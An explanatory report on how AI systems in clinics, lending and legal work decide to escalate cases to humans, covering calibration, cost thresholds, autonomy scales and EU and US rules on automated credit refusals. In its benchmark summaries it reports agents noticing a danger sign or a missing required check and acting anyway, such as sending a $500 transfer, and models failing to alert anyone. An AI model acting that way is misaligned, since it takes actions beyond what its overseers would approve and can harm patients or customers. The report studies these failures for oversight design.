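# When AI systems in healthcare, finance and law should escalate to a human, and how the escalation is recorded

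## What escalation means and how its errors are counted

An AI system that handles routine requests for a clinic, a bank or a legal department must decide in each case whether to act alone or escalate. Escalation means handing the case to a human or asking a human to approve a proposed action.

A patient who takes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, asks an AI system for a prescription refill. If the message gives the dose and the patient's condition hasn't changed, the system can handle the request. If the dose is missing, the system has to ask for it. If the patient later mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which are signs of too much thyroid hormone, the system should escalate to a clinician immediately. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a test from scenarios like this one in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 situations by hand, each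 with a clean version and four others that keep the same request but change the right action by making a fact missing, out of date, contradictory or late.

For customer service, *SCOPE* (2026) counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the user to a live agent, opens a ticket for a human specialist or tells the user that a human will get in touch. Giving out a phone number does not count, because the user still has to make the call. By that standard, a medical chatbot that only advises a patient to see a doctor has not escalated. An answer of "indeterminate" is not an escalation either. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, treats that answer as a possible correct result of the task and treats sending the result to a human as a separate decision.

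Asking for a missing fact is different from handing a case to a human, and models often disagree about when to ask. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra) a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, they did not all choose the same action. Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had everything, though nothing in the prompt indicated that the evidence was complete. A test that offered only "decide" or "abstain" would not have distinguished these requests from deferrals to a clinician.

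### Handover, approval and later review

In a handover, the person takes over the whole case and the system does nothing further. The clinician who receives the levothyroxine message, for example, reads the history, calls the patient about the palpitations and decides what to do about the dose.

An approval is narrower than an escalation, because the system does the work and stops before one step until a human approves or rejects it, for instance before it sends a loan refusal or returns a marked-up contract to the other side. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval gates for irreversible actions separately from criteria for escalation, then combines them in a single rule: escalate if the estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if it costs more than the system may spend. In an approval, the reviewer, the human who receives the case,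 sees the system's answer first. This leaves more room than an escalation does for automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A reviewer's decision that differs from the proposal is an override.

In both arrangements, a person reviews the decision before it takes effect, so both are forms of prior review. In later review, a person checks the decision after it has taken effect. This is not escalation, because the system has already acted. A lender can reopen a refused application weeks later with little harm beyond frustrating the applicant, but a patient may already have a wrong refill at home by the time anyone checks it.

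### What triggers an escalation

The condition that causes an escalation is its trigger, and the simplest trigger is a fixed rule. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers an AI system that renews prescriptions. If the system finds that the patient has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a licensed provider. Similarly, a lender could escalate every loan above a set sum, and a legal department could escalate every clause on unlimited liability.

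Fixed rules are easy to check afterwards, but they catch only what their author foresaw. Zheng and colleagues wrote word-pattern rules to detect danger signs, contradictions and missing facts, then tested them on 30 phrases they were built to catch and on a paraphrase of each. The rules caught all 30 originals but none of the paraphrases. For example, they flagged "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea". They also raised false alarms, as when a pattern meant to detect a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number".

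Low confidence is another trigger. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system that uses CT scans to estimate the probability that a lung nodule is malignant, then selects cases for a specialist based on that probability.

Missing or contradictory information can also be a reason to escalate. If a loan application lacks proof of income, the system should first ask the applicant for it, and escalate to a person if no answer comes. Contradictions are harder to handle. In one test case from Zheng and colleagues, the system is asked to give a patient potassium. The morning's blood test showed a low level of 3.1, but a newer one showed a high level of 5.9, with a note that the sample might have been damaged. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, identified the danger in its stated reason and declined the task at 95% confidence, but alerted nobody.

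A system should escalate to a clinician when there are signs of danger, such as the thyroid patient's palpitations, even when the rest of the request is in order. This trigger works only if the system has information about the symptom. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, ran ten models through 1,200 conversations with simulated patients and found that agents often carried out administrative requests without any clinical screening. Pass rates for the quality of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest.

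Finally, a case may be escalated because someone asks for it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that patients and pharmacists can request a physician's review of a prescription renewal at any time. It makes sense to count these cases separately, because the patient is entitled to the review no matter how accurate the system is.

### Confidence and calibration

A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. When confidence falls below a set threshold, the case goes to a human. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be compared with the use of a reviewer's time, and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for this relation.

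How well an escalation threshold works depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a system decides 100 loan applications with 90% confidence in each. A lender who escalates only decisions below 85% confidence would let all 100 through and expect about 10 errors. If only 70 of the decisions are right, the lender has let through 30 errors.

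The gap can be much wider than that. Zheng and colleagues asked five models for a confidence figure with every decision. Average confidence ranged from 83% to 95%, while the share of acceptable decisions ranged from 39% to 85%. Confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions, and a tuned rule that used confidence alone changed none of the models' actions. The models were small, with between 1.7 and 9.7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would perform.

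Good calibration is not enough either. A system that reports 85% confidence on every case and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to pass on. Wrong answers must also have lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, and random confidence levels would score 0.5. The five models scored between 0.48 and 0.77, and the best calibrated scored only 0.67.

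### The four outcomes

A system can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to escalate a case to a human. A missed escalation is a case the system handled alone that should have gone to a human. An unnecessary escalation is a case the system sent to a human but could have handled correctly itself.

Several measures follow, and they have different denominators:

- The escalation rate is the share of all cases that go to a human.
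- The missed-escalation rate is the share of missed cases among those that needed a human. One minus this rate is the system's sensitivity.
- The unnecessary-escalation rate is the share of unnecessary escalations among cases that did not need a human. One minus this rate is its specificity.

A bad system can score well on any one of these measures. The smallest model that Zheng and colleagues tested made no unnecessary escalations and chose acceptably in 91% of the clean cases, but it missed 97% of the escalations it should have made because it hardly ever escalated. Even with instructions to look for uncertainty and danger, the five models missed between 32% and 97% of necessary escalations. Adding the word-pattern rules cut that range to between 12% and 24%, but led to unnecessary escalations in 7% to 17% of the cases that needed none. Given how the rules performed on paraphrases, the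 improvement probably would not carry over to real patients' messages.

How bad that trade is depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The researchers weighted a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one, and said that this ratio measured neither clinical harm nor staffing costs.

Error counts also depend on who decides that a case needed a human. In this benchmark, a single author decided without a clinician's check, and 46 of the 320 test cases had more than one acceptable action. Some escalations will also look unnecessary in hindsight. If a system's confidence is well calibrated, it would get six in ten of its 60%-confidence cases right. Sending all of those cases to a person therefore produces six unnecessary escalations for every four useful ones, but it can still be the right policy where errors have serious consequences.

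### Why escalated cases alone cannot reveal the missed ones

Suppose a clinic's system handles 1,000 refill requests in a month and escalates 280 of them, an escalation rate of 28%. Physicians read all 280 and conclude that 200 needed their attention and 80 did not. The clinic now knows that 71% of its escalations were worthwhile, but not how many of the other 720 requests should have been escalated. The system could have missed none or 300, and the 280 files would look the same.

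To find out, someone has to review cases the system handled alone. The clinic draws 72 of the 720 at random, and a physician finds that 4 should have been escalated. That is 5.6%, which suggests about 40 missed cases among the 720. The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95% interval, calculated with the standard exact method for proportions, runs from about 11 to 98 missed cases.

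| | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Handled alone (estimate) | 40 (11 to 98) | 680 (622 to 709) | 720 |

The missed-escalation rate is then 40 out of 240, or 17%, but it could plausibly be as low as 5% or as high as 33%. The system could therefore be fairly careful, or it could miss a third of the serious cases. This uncertainty also affects the choice of threshold. If a missed case is five times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, 40 missed cases outweigh the 80 unnecessary escalations, but 11, the low end of the range, would not.

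If the physician had found no missed cases among the 72, the same method would still allow for up to 36 among the 720. A larger sample would narrow the interval. Complaints can't replace a random sample, because patients who don't notice that they received the wrong refill won't complain. Counting these errors requires an escalation record for each of the 720 cases as well as the 280. The record stores the information the system received, which triggers fired and which did not, who reviewed the case, and what they decided.

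### From advice to delegated action

How much harm a missed escalation can do depends on what the system may do by itself. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November, propose a scale of clinical autonomy with five levels, A0 to A4. Applied to the refill request, it looks roughly like this:

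| Level | What the system does | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Explains what the drug does and how refills work | A clinician handles the request throughout |
| A1, advisory decision support | Suggests to the clinician that a renewal is appropriate | The clinician decides and writes the renewal |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a renewal ready to send | The clinician approves each one before it goes out |
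| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends renewals that fall within set limits | The clinician sees a case beforehand only if the system escalates it |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over time and adapts it | As at A3, with triggers that must keep working as the treatment changes |

The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. For example, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* that the AI act alone on some patients' cases and support the clinician on the rest.

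For escalation, the distinction between A2 and A3 matters most. At A2, every renewal waits for explicit approval. If the system fails to flag the thyroid patient's palpitations, the physician can still notice them, and the main worry is that the physician will approve without reading. At A3, no one authorizes individual renewals at the time, so the 40 missed cases from the clinic's example go straight to the pharmacy. Only the triggers could have sent them to a physician first.

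Draft legislation that Utah published on November 24, 2026 draws a similar line. It sorts systems into three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a provider's decision. A "directive" system acts under a written protocol before a provider reviews the action. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar progression for agents in general, in which the user's role shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

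Most healthcare agents are still low on these scales. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users, found that the agents work under near-total human oversight. Evidence about the higher levels is also limited. Ardic (2026) reviewed research on clinical agents and found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. Liu and Liu consider that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given task, and do not treat moving up the scale as a goal in itself.

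## Loan approvals: an experiment on when language models escalate

A lender that lets an AI system decide loan applications has to choose a threshold for escalating them to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive this threshold from two costs, then test whether language models escalate in a way that is consistent with any such threshold.

### The threshold formula

The two costs are the price of a review and the price of a wrong decision. A correct decision costs nothing. If the system has a probability p of being right, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong decision. Escalating costs one review, whatever the system would have answered. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

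cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of a wrong decision

and solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of a wrong decision)

Suppose a review costs $50 in underwriter time and a wrong decision costs the lender $200. The system should escalate when its confidence is below 1 − 50/200, or 75%. At 80% confidence, a decision without review has an expected cost of $40 (20% of $200), which is less than the cost of a review, so the system should decide by itself. At 70% confidence, the expected cost is $60, so it should escalate.

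Assigning the same cost to every error is a simplification, since approving a loan that goes bad usually costs a lender more than refusing a good one. If a wrong approval cost $1,000 and a wrong refusal $200, the system would need 95% confidence to approve but only 75% to refuse. Refusals would then be easier to automate than approvals, although the law gives refused applicants rights that aren't reflected in the lender's costs.

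The formula also assumes that the system's confidence is well calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. If a system overstates its confidence by 15 points, a 75% threshold makes it escalate only when its true chance of being right is below 60%. With a true chance of 62%, it would decide the application itself at an expected cost of $76, when a review would have cost $50.

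### When the reviewer can be wrong

In the experiment, every escalated case ends in a correct decision by definition, because the researchers count whatever the human decided as the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, some caused by automation bias.

The following extension is not from the paper. If reviewers get 10% of escalated applications wrong, escalating an application costs $50 for the review plus an average of $20 for errors (10% of $200), or $70 in total.

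| System's confidence | Acting alone | Escalating, reviewer always right | Escalating, reviewer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $40 | $50 | $70 |
| 70% | $60 | $50 | $70 |
| 60% | $80 | $50 | $70 |

The system should now decide the application at 70% confidence itself, because acting alone costs $60 and escalating costs $70. The threshold has fallen to 65%. In general, it equals the reviewer's accuracy minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost, here 90% − 25%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same expression for a weaker model that can pass its work to a stronger one.

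If reviewers are right only 75% of the time, the threshold drops to 50%. In a yes-or-no decision, a calibrated system that picks the more likely answer is always at least 50% confident. So with these costs, a lender whose reviewers are right less than 75% of the time would never gain by escalating.

The right threshold depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the escalated cases, which are likely to be harder than average. In Shaikh's test on 257 programming tasks, the stronger model solved 81% of all the tasks, but only 56% of those that the weaker model had failed. A lender that measured its underwriters on ordinary applications could similarly overestimate their accuracy on escalated ones and set the threshold too high.

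### How the experiment worked

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju drew 20,000 loan applications from LendingClub, a US online lender. Half had been accepted and half rejected. In a typical application, the applicant wants $12,000 to consolidate debts, has been employed for five years, and has a credit score of 712 and a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3%.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model explained its reasoning in one sentence and predicted whether the lender had approved the application. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate.

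Most prompts also gave the language model an outside estimate of its chance of being right, much as a scoring tool might in a real lending system. For example, a prompt might include a result from a decision tree, a simple statistical model, showing that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. The researchers could then compare escalation rates at different levels of accuracy without relying on the language model's own estimate.

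The researchers ran the same procedure on hotel bookings (whether the guest would cancel), Wikipedia comments (whether readers labelled the comment toxic) and film ratings (which of two films a person preferred). They used a fifth dataset, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a robustness check. They tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. Most conditions used 250 scenarios, but those with extended reasoning used 50.

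The loan labels record whether the lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. If the lender turned away people who would have repaid, a model that copied all of the lender's decisions would still score 100%. The experiment therefore tests how well models predict an underwriter's decision and identify the cases they can't predict, not how well they judge credit risk. No underwriter received the escalated applications, so the experiment doesn't show what a reviewer would have done with them.

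### Thresholds from 53% to over 100%

Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

For each implicit threshold, the last column below gives the one ratio of error cost to review cost that would make that threshold the right choice, calculated by working the formula in reverse.

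| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The prompts had not yet mentioned any costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a lender whose errors cost four times as much as a review would get too few escalations from GPT-5-mini and too many from Llama 4 Maverick. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the GPT-5 family showed the reverse.

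A threshold above 100% means only that the fitted line is still above 50% escalation when accuracy reaches 100%. Several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose, so a straight line describes them only roughly. The gap between 53% and 92% is large enough to take seriously, unlike the one between 91% and 92%.

The researchers also measured overconfidence indirectly. They removed the signal, recorded how often the model escalated, and looked up the signal accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalated as often without a signal as it had with a 90% accurate signal, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The inference holds only if removing the signal changes nothing but the model's estimate of its accuracy. Where the escalation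 rate both rose and fell as signal accuracy increased, one rate could also correspond to several accuracies. The 66% is less direct evidence than asking models for their confidence and checking it.

GPT-5-mini's estimated belief about its accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the average hid large errors. The belief was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The same model could therefore send a lender unnecessary escalations and fail to escalate comments that a website's moderators should review.

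### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, as in the $50 and $200 example. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
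| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its choices about escalation did not improve. They improved only when it had both the costs and more room to reason. A percentage from 50 scenarios can be off by up to 14 points either way. These figures are less variable because they pool several conditions, and the gains from combining the two changes (17 and 22 points) are probably real. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

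Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behavior, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly 100% of the time in nearly every test, including those on film ratings, which were not part of the training, and its lowest score was 98.3%.

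Without the signal, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% on loans and hotel bookings. The model still did the same calculation but made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. The exact figure hardly matters at extreme cost ratios, which kept the average up. At a ratio of four to one, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

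So the training taught the model to do arithmetic with a number it was given. A lender that has a reliable accuracy figure for each application could make the same comparison in one line of code, and the training does not supply that figure to lenders who lack it.

### From the reject option to cascades

The threshold rule is much older than language models. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, known as the reject option, the machine leaves a character unnamed when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from rejecting it.

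The reject option treats whoever takes over as equally good at everything. Research on learning to defer, including a 2018 paper by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, drops that assumption. The system uses past cases to learn where the expert does better than it does, and its developers train the predictions and the rule for handing over together. Suppose underwriters are good at judging self-employed applicants but poor at spotting forged payslips. A system that learned this could escalate the first kind of case and keep the second even when it is equally confident in both, which a single confidence threshold can't do.

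Most systems choose who handles a task before the model starts or after it finishes. Shaikh's newer method chooses while the model is still writing. A small model continually estimates its chance of success from how uncertain it is about each token (a word or part of a word), and stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Shaikh calls this self-escalation, although the task goes to a stronger model rather than to a person.

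In the programming test, the small model abandoned 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved about 75% of the tasks, compared with 62% for the small model alone. A system that waited for every answer to finish would have needed to generate over 40% more text to reach the same accuracy. Stopping early means relying on a less informative estimate, which was barely better than chance at the start of an answer and most informative at the end.

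Confident errors are the main danger for this method, as for any threshold. In a simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A lender might easily mistake the lower escalation rate for an improvement.

A cascade is a chain of models in which each one passes on the cases it can't handle. Fanconi and van der Schaar put a human at the end. Their small model answers if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise a larger model tries. The case goes to the human when the estimate of confidence is too uncertain. This rule differs from the threshold in the loan example. If the larger model has 55% confidence in its answer and there is little doubt about that 55%, the cascade gives the answer without asking the human.

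The cascade was tested on four sets of multiple-choice questions, two from school science and two from medical exams. On three of the sets, it had a lower combined cost of errors, computing and human help than either model alone. On the fourth, which came from US medical board exams, the benefit was unclear, probably because the confidence estimates were poor. The human in these tests was simulated and always gave the right answer, so the results depend on the same assumption about reviewers as the loan experiment.

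A second stage improves accuracy only if it gets right some cases that the first gets wrong, according to *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026). One of its cascades made 8 more correct decisions out of 600 than the better model alone, too few to rule out chance, though the cascade cost less than half as much to run. The same should hold for people, so an underwriter who relies on the same credit score as the system and reads it the same way will repeat many of its errors.

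Confidence can be estimated from past human decisions instead of from the model. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used a language model to sort cancer patients' treatments into first, second and later lines of therapy. They estimated confidence from decisions that clinicians had already made, and sent the patients whose results had the least support from those decisions for review first. Errors fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 45% of the patients. Clinicians had to review 62% to reach the same level when the model's own stated confidence set the order, and 82% when patients were selected at random. A lender could use its files of past reviews in a similar way.

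### Tests on stronger models

The loan experiment included no flagship model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Other work from 2026 has tested some flagship models from these companies, but all those tested are older than the strongest models available in December 2026.

Calibration has improved, at least on some questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17 for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 5 for the one human who took the test. The gap can be much wider on very hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 50 points for Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

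A well-calibrated model may still fail to act on its confidence. Wang and colleagues told ten models that they would get one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. A penalty of 3 gives the same 75% threshold as the loan example, and a penalty of 100 gives 99%. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. When the researchers themselves applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten scored better. But on Humanity's Last Exam, all ten still scored worse than if they had declined every question, because they were too often confident and wrong.

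GPT-5-mini was in both studies, and it did respond to stated costs in the loan experiment. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model had an accuracy figure in the loan experiment, while in Wang and colleagues' study it had to rely on its own confidence.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Two mid-sized models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, adjusted to a threshold when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased how often they declined by only about 3 percentage points. Most of the smaller models hardly responded to the threshold even when they were given the probability.

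The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the threshold. Moon gave twelve small models a 75% threshold and found that adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. So if a lender tells a model to escalate when unsure and escalations rise, that doesn't show that the model is following the threshold.

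Moon also used questions with known answers to correct the models' confidence, then applied thresholds outside the model. The share of questions answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction did not always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about less familiar subjects, the results at 75% were worse than declining every question. A lender could have the same problem if it calibrated a model on last year's applicants and then started lending to a different group.

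Agents that can take actions may also notice a reason to stop but carry on anyway. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59% of those where they should have refused or asked a question.

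The agents were no more careful with actions that changed something than with requests for information. In one simulated banking task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote that a required check was missing and then sent $500 anyway. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. A rule in the payment software that blocks any transfer without the check would have prevented those failures, but a better estimate of confidence would not have.

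Agents also underuse help when it is available. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 faced 115 questions that called for a more expensive research tool. It gave up on 45 of them and never used the tool. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) found that leading coding agents did far worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask about missing or contradictory instructions. Training improved a 32-billion-parameter model, and the improvement carried over to another kind of programming task. Unlike the fine-tuned loan model, this model had to find out for itself that something was missing.

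The most practical comparison for anyone choosing a model is how much human review each one needs. *READY or Not* tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. On its own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% accuracy with human reviewers, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If the same held for loan applications, a lender who chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would pay for about a third more reviews.

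## Credit refusals: the right to a human decision and to reasons

A lender that sets its escalation threshold by cost alone will automate any refusal that would cost it little if wrong, even if the applicant badly needs the loan. The law gives applicants some protection. The European Union restricts automated refusals and lets applicants ask for a human to intervene. The United States has no general right to a human decision, but a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made it.

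### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In those cases the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

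Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which makes it hard to say who decided to refuse a loan. The agency can argue that it only supplied a score, and the lender can argue that one of its employees made the decision. If both are right, Article 22 applies to neither company.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency, began when a lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions, an argument the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected.

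The Court held that the score itself could be a decision, reading the word broadly enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. That calculation was automatic, so the remaining question was how it affected the applicant. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produced it has made an automated decision.

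The judges also considered that, under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law provided one. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU added that any national law authorizing automated decisions must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and challenge the result.

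How far the ruling reaches depends on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding that refusals were nearly certain. The Court gave no percentage, and a score that a bank weighs against several other factors might fall outside the rule.

Suppose a lender's underwriters review 100 applications with low scores and refuse 98. Every file names a human reviewer, but the pattern resembles the one in SCHUFA. The underwriters may be deferring to the score, or the score may be accurate and the underwriters careful. To find out which, the lender could give underwriters some of the applications without the score and see whether they reach the same decisions. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, the reviewer in each case must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the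 relevant data.

Even when Article 22 applies, a human does not have to see the application before the lender refuses it. If the lender relies on the contract exception, for example, an automated system can issue the refusal. The applicant can then ask for a human to review it, but only if they know they can.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from November 20, 2026, covers more cases. It gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right therefore applies even if an underwriter signed off on the decision, and the consumer doesn't have to prove that the score determined it.

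### Explaining the procedure actually applied

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who doesn't know why they were refused. The CJEU addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

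CK asked how the agency had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had failed to explain the result adequately, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted that the agency had done enough.

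When CK challenged the council, a second court appointed an expert to work out what a proper explanation would contain. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth.

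The CJEU agreed that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but described it differently. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company must still explain its model even if the model is complex.

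The words "actually applied" mean that if the profile behind the phone company's refusal differed from the one CK received, the agency has to explain the difference. It can do that only if it has kept the profile it sent to the phone company.

A company can no longer withhold information from an applicant just by claiming that it is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when this would reveal a trade secret. The following month, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to draw its attention to the judgment.

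The Court left the Austrian court to apply the ruling and did not order the agency to hand over everything on the expert's list. The ruling came more than five years after the first court found in CK's favor. The dispute was over €10 a month, and few refused applicants would persist for that long.

### The US notice of reasons

In the United States, a lender's duty to explain a credit refusal doesn't depend on how automated the decision was. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a consumer's application to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The National Consumer Law Center explained in August 2026, in answers to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, that the lender's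 statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal ones, even when AI made the decision (NCLC, 2026).

Under Regulation B, a lender can't just tell rejected applicants that they failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. But the regulation's official commentary allows very short reasons. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

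The commentary also covers escalated applications. Some lenders approve high scores, refuse low ones and send those in between to a person. If the person refuses, the lender must draw the reasons in its notice from both the score and the human assessment. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. A lender therefore has to know which stage produced a refusal before it can write a lawful notice.

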